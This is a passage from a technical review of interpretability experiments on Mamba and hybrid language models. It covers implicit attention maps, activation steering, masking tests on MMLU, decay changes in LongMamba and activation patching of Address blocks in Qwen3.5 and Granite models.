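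Inside layer 39, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the convolution's inputs separately for each distance. The important input was the one from one position back, at the token just after each name. In "Isaac, Lucas", the recurrence therefore picks up "Isaac" at the comma. A core map of this layer should show the name's contribution in the comma's column, so a researcher who cut only the "Isaac" column would wrongly conclude that the layer does not use the name. The whole-block matrix, which includes the convolution, moves this weight back to the name's column. The experiment therefore corrects the core map's attribution and supports including the convolution, although they did not compute either matrix.

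They also noticed that the filter's weight for the input three positions back was always zero in this model, which they attribute to a probable bug in Mamba's training code. So the convolution leaks information from each input into two later positions instead of three.

### Steering through the recurrence's input

Knowing where layer 39 stores a name lets researchers steer the model, or change its output by editing its activations. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the recurrence's input at the token after each name, across 50 to 100 examples for each name and position. To replace one name with another, they subtracted the old name's average and added the new name's. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the model's output then favoured the new name.

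Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable. Averages from the fourth and fifth, where a name occurs for the second time, were much less interchangeable with these. An earlier layer must therefore supply this layer with some information about whether a name is new or repeated.

This is good evidence that the recurrence takes the names from these positions, but it does not confirm the size of any weight. Mamba-1 computes its keys, queries and step sizes from the same input, so the edit changes the coefficients as well as the content. To test the weights, one would have to hold the coefficients at their recorded values, change the input, and compare the change in the output with the weight times the change in the input.

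### Keeping only the cells that should matter

A knockout tests whether the model needs a link. The opposite test deletes everything except the links named in an explanation and checks whether they are enough. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) did this for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark in which the model answers with a letter.

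They describe a two-step mechanism. A gather head collects information about each answer option at the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in a later layer then attends to these line breaks from the end of the prompt, giving more weight to the correct one. In a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, performance on the task depends mostly on one head of each kind. With both heads, accuracy is 66.3 per cent. It falls to 24.4 per cent without the gather head and 25.6 per cent without the aggregate head, which is no better than guessing.

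Bick and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses Mamba-1. They pruned both models and masked the implicit attention of the heads that remained in the last two layers. The masks limited gather heads to cells within an answer option and aggregate heads to the columns of the final line breaks. Accuracy did not fall, presumably compared with the pruned models before masking, because pruning alone left Falcon-Mamba with only 86 per cent of its score with four aggregate channels.

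Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the most specific support for an implicit map. The researchers specified a small set of cells in a few heads' maps in advance, removed the rest of those maps, and found that the model still worked. The result covers only those heads, one kind of question and a very regular prompt, so it provides little evidence about maps of ordinary text.

The unmasked Mamba maps are smoother than Llama's, and the aggregate heads also give weight to tokens next to the line breaks. Bick and colleagues interpret this as poor focus caused by the compressed state. The convolution could explain part of it, since it mixes a line break's input into the tokens just after it. Either way, the masking experiment shows that the model does not need the extra cells.

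The paper gives separate evidence that recurrent layers aggregate less well. A model assembled from Mamba-2 layers, each trained on its own to imitate one layer of Llama, scored 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67 for Llama. For most layers, putting back Llama's original layer alone helped little or lowered the score. Restoring the layer with the strongest aggregate heads raised the score from 33 to 50 per cent, and restoring just one of that layer's heads raised it from 33 to 44.

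In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, the softmax layers perform the aggregation. Bick and colleagues zeroed the last row of the attention map in nine softmax heads, although the paper's overview mentions six. Accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed at 70. Because the intervention was on softmax maps, the result does not bear on implicit ones.

### Changing the decay

In LongMamba, Ye and colleagues changed one factor of the map, the decay, instead of deleting cells. If decay stops a channel from reaching far back, weaker decay should improve performance on long texts.

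Ye and colleagues first sort the channels by how much of an initial write survives over the training length. A channel counts as long-range, or "global", if the surviving fraction exceeds a threshold. In these channels, the model skips tokens whose step sizes fall below a cut-off. The cut-off rises with the length of the text, so that the total decay over a long text stays close to that over a training text. They set the cut-offs from five sample texts.

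The table gives average scores on LongBench-E. The third column expresses the threshold as the time a write takes to lose half its strength, assuming a constant decay.

| Model | Surviving fraction required | Half-life at the threshold | Unmodified | LongMamba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-1.4B | $10^{-30}$ | About 20 tokens | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 0.05 | About 460 tokens | 8.2 | 17.3 |
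| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | $10^{-5}$ | About 240 tokens | 11.4 | 17.8 |

The threshold separates long-reach channels from the rest in Mamba2-1.3B but hardly does so in Mamba-1.4B, where a channel that loses half of every write within 20 tokens still counts as global. The gain in Mamba-1.4B therefore can't establish that a few long-reach channels were the bottleneck.

Ye and colleagues chose the thresholds on LongBench-E, which inflates the results somewhat. But in Mamba2-1.3B every threshold they tried, from 0.075 down to $10^{-5}$, gave at least 14.9. Scores also improved without new tuning on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, where Zamba2's average rose from 7.0 to 31.6 per cent at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7 to 13.8 per cent at 32,000.

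These results support the decay factor in the implicit map but do not isolate its effect. A skipped token neither fades the state nor writes to it, so some of the improvement may come from a less cluttered state. Setting the decay factor of these tokens to one while keeping their writes would separate the two effects. The method does not use the query-key part of the map, so the results do not test that part.

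### What a softmax map leaves out in a hybrid model

In their dictionary experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues found that three Gated DeltaNet layers determine which entry the next softmax layer looks up. They call the three layers the Address block and the softmax layer the reader. Their other interventions show how the block determines the entry.

A softmax weight depends on a query and a key, so the block could be acting on either. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. In the intact model, the right entry receives roughly 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. With the query from the run without the block, the ratio falls to about 4, and the reader picks the right entry in only about half of the prompts. With the keys from that run instead, the ratio is still about 120 and the reader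 always picks the right entry, so the block mainly builds the query.

They also repeated the copying experiment with activations other than the block's output. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B then gave the other prompt's answer.

| Copied from the other prompt | Answer follows the other prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Address block's output at the last token | 0.99 |
| Address block's recurrent states just before the last token | 0.99 |
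| Address block's input at the last token | 0.00 |
| Recurrent states of the first block, or of the block before the Address block | 0.00 |
| Output of any other recurrent block at the last token | 0.00 |

The key in question thus reaches the last token through the Address block's recurrent state.

When the question changes from mango to ginger, the bright cell in the reader's heatmap moves from the mango entry to the ginger entry, although the dictionary and the last token are the same in both prompts. The query vector differs, but the heatmap shows only the result of comparing that vector with the keys.

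The visible lookup may not determine the answer. Granite-4.0-7B has two readers, each with its own Address block. When Zeng and colleagues copied only the first block's output from another prompt, the first reader put 0.80 of its attention on that prompt's entry, but the answer changed in only 3 per cent of cases because the second reader still had the original query. Copying both blocks' outputs changed every answer.

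Deleting a block is a less reliable test than copying its output, as the next table shows for the same task.

| Model | Accuracy without the Address block | Answers redirected by copying its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite-4.0-7B (both blocks) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

In Qwen3.5-9B, deletion alone would suggest that the block is irrelevant, because later layers compensate for its absence. The same can happen when a researcher zeroes an entry of an implicit map, so the model may have used that link even if the answer stays the same.

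A large drop in accuracy can also mislead, because the model may need a block for something other than carrying information between tokens. Deleting the first recurrent block of Qwen3.5-9B reduced accuracy to 0.01, but when Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear projection that treats each token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00. This task therefore doesn't need the block's links between tokens, although language modelling in general got worse (perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7).

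The Address block needs its links. Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite-4.0-1B's Address block with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.24 with a token-by-token projection and 0.28 when they silenced the mixing in the transplanted block. Qwen's block uses the delta rule and Granite's uses Mamba-2, so the block's role does not seem to depend on a particular update rule.

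Zeng and colleagues showed that softmax maps alone are not enough to explain a hybrid model, but they computed no implicit attention matrices and so did not test whether such maps are accurate. Their results do suggest a direct test. If the value map of the Address block links the last token to the word "mango" in the question, cutting that link in all three layers of the block should make the reader lose its target. Cutting it in one layer would probably not be enough, since copying the output of any single layer of the block never changed the answer in Qwen3.5-9B. Larger models would need wider cuts. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying the outputs of any single block did not redirect the answer, but copying those of five blocks together did so in 98 per cent of cases.
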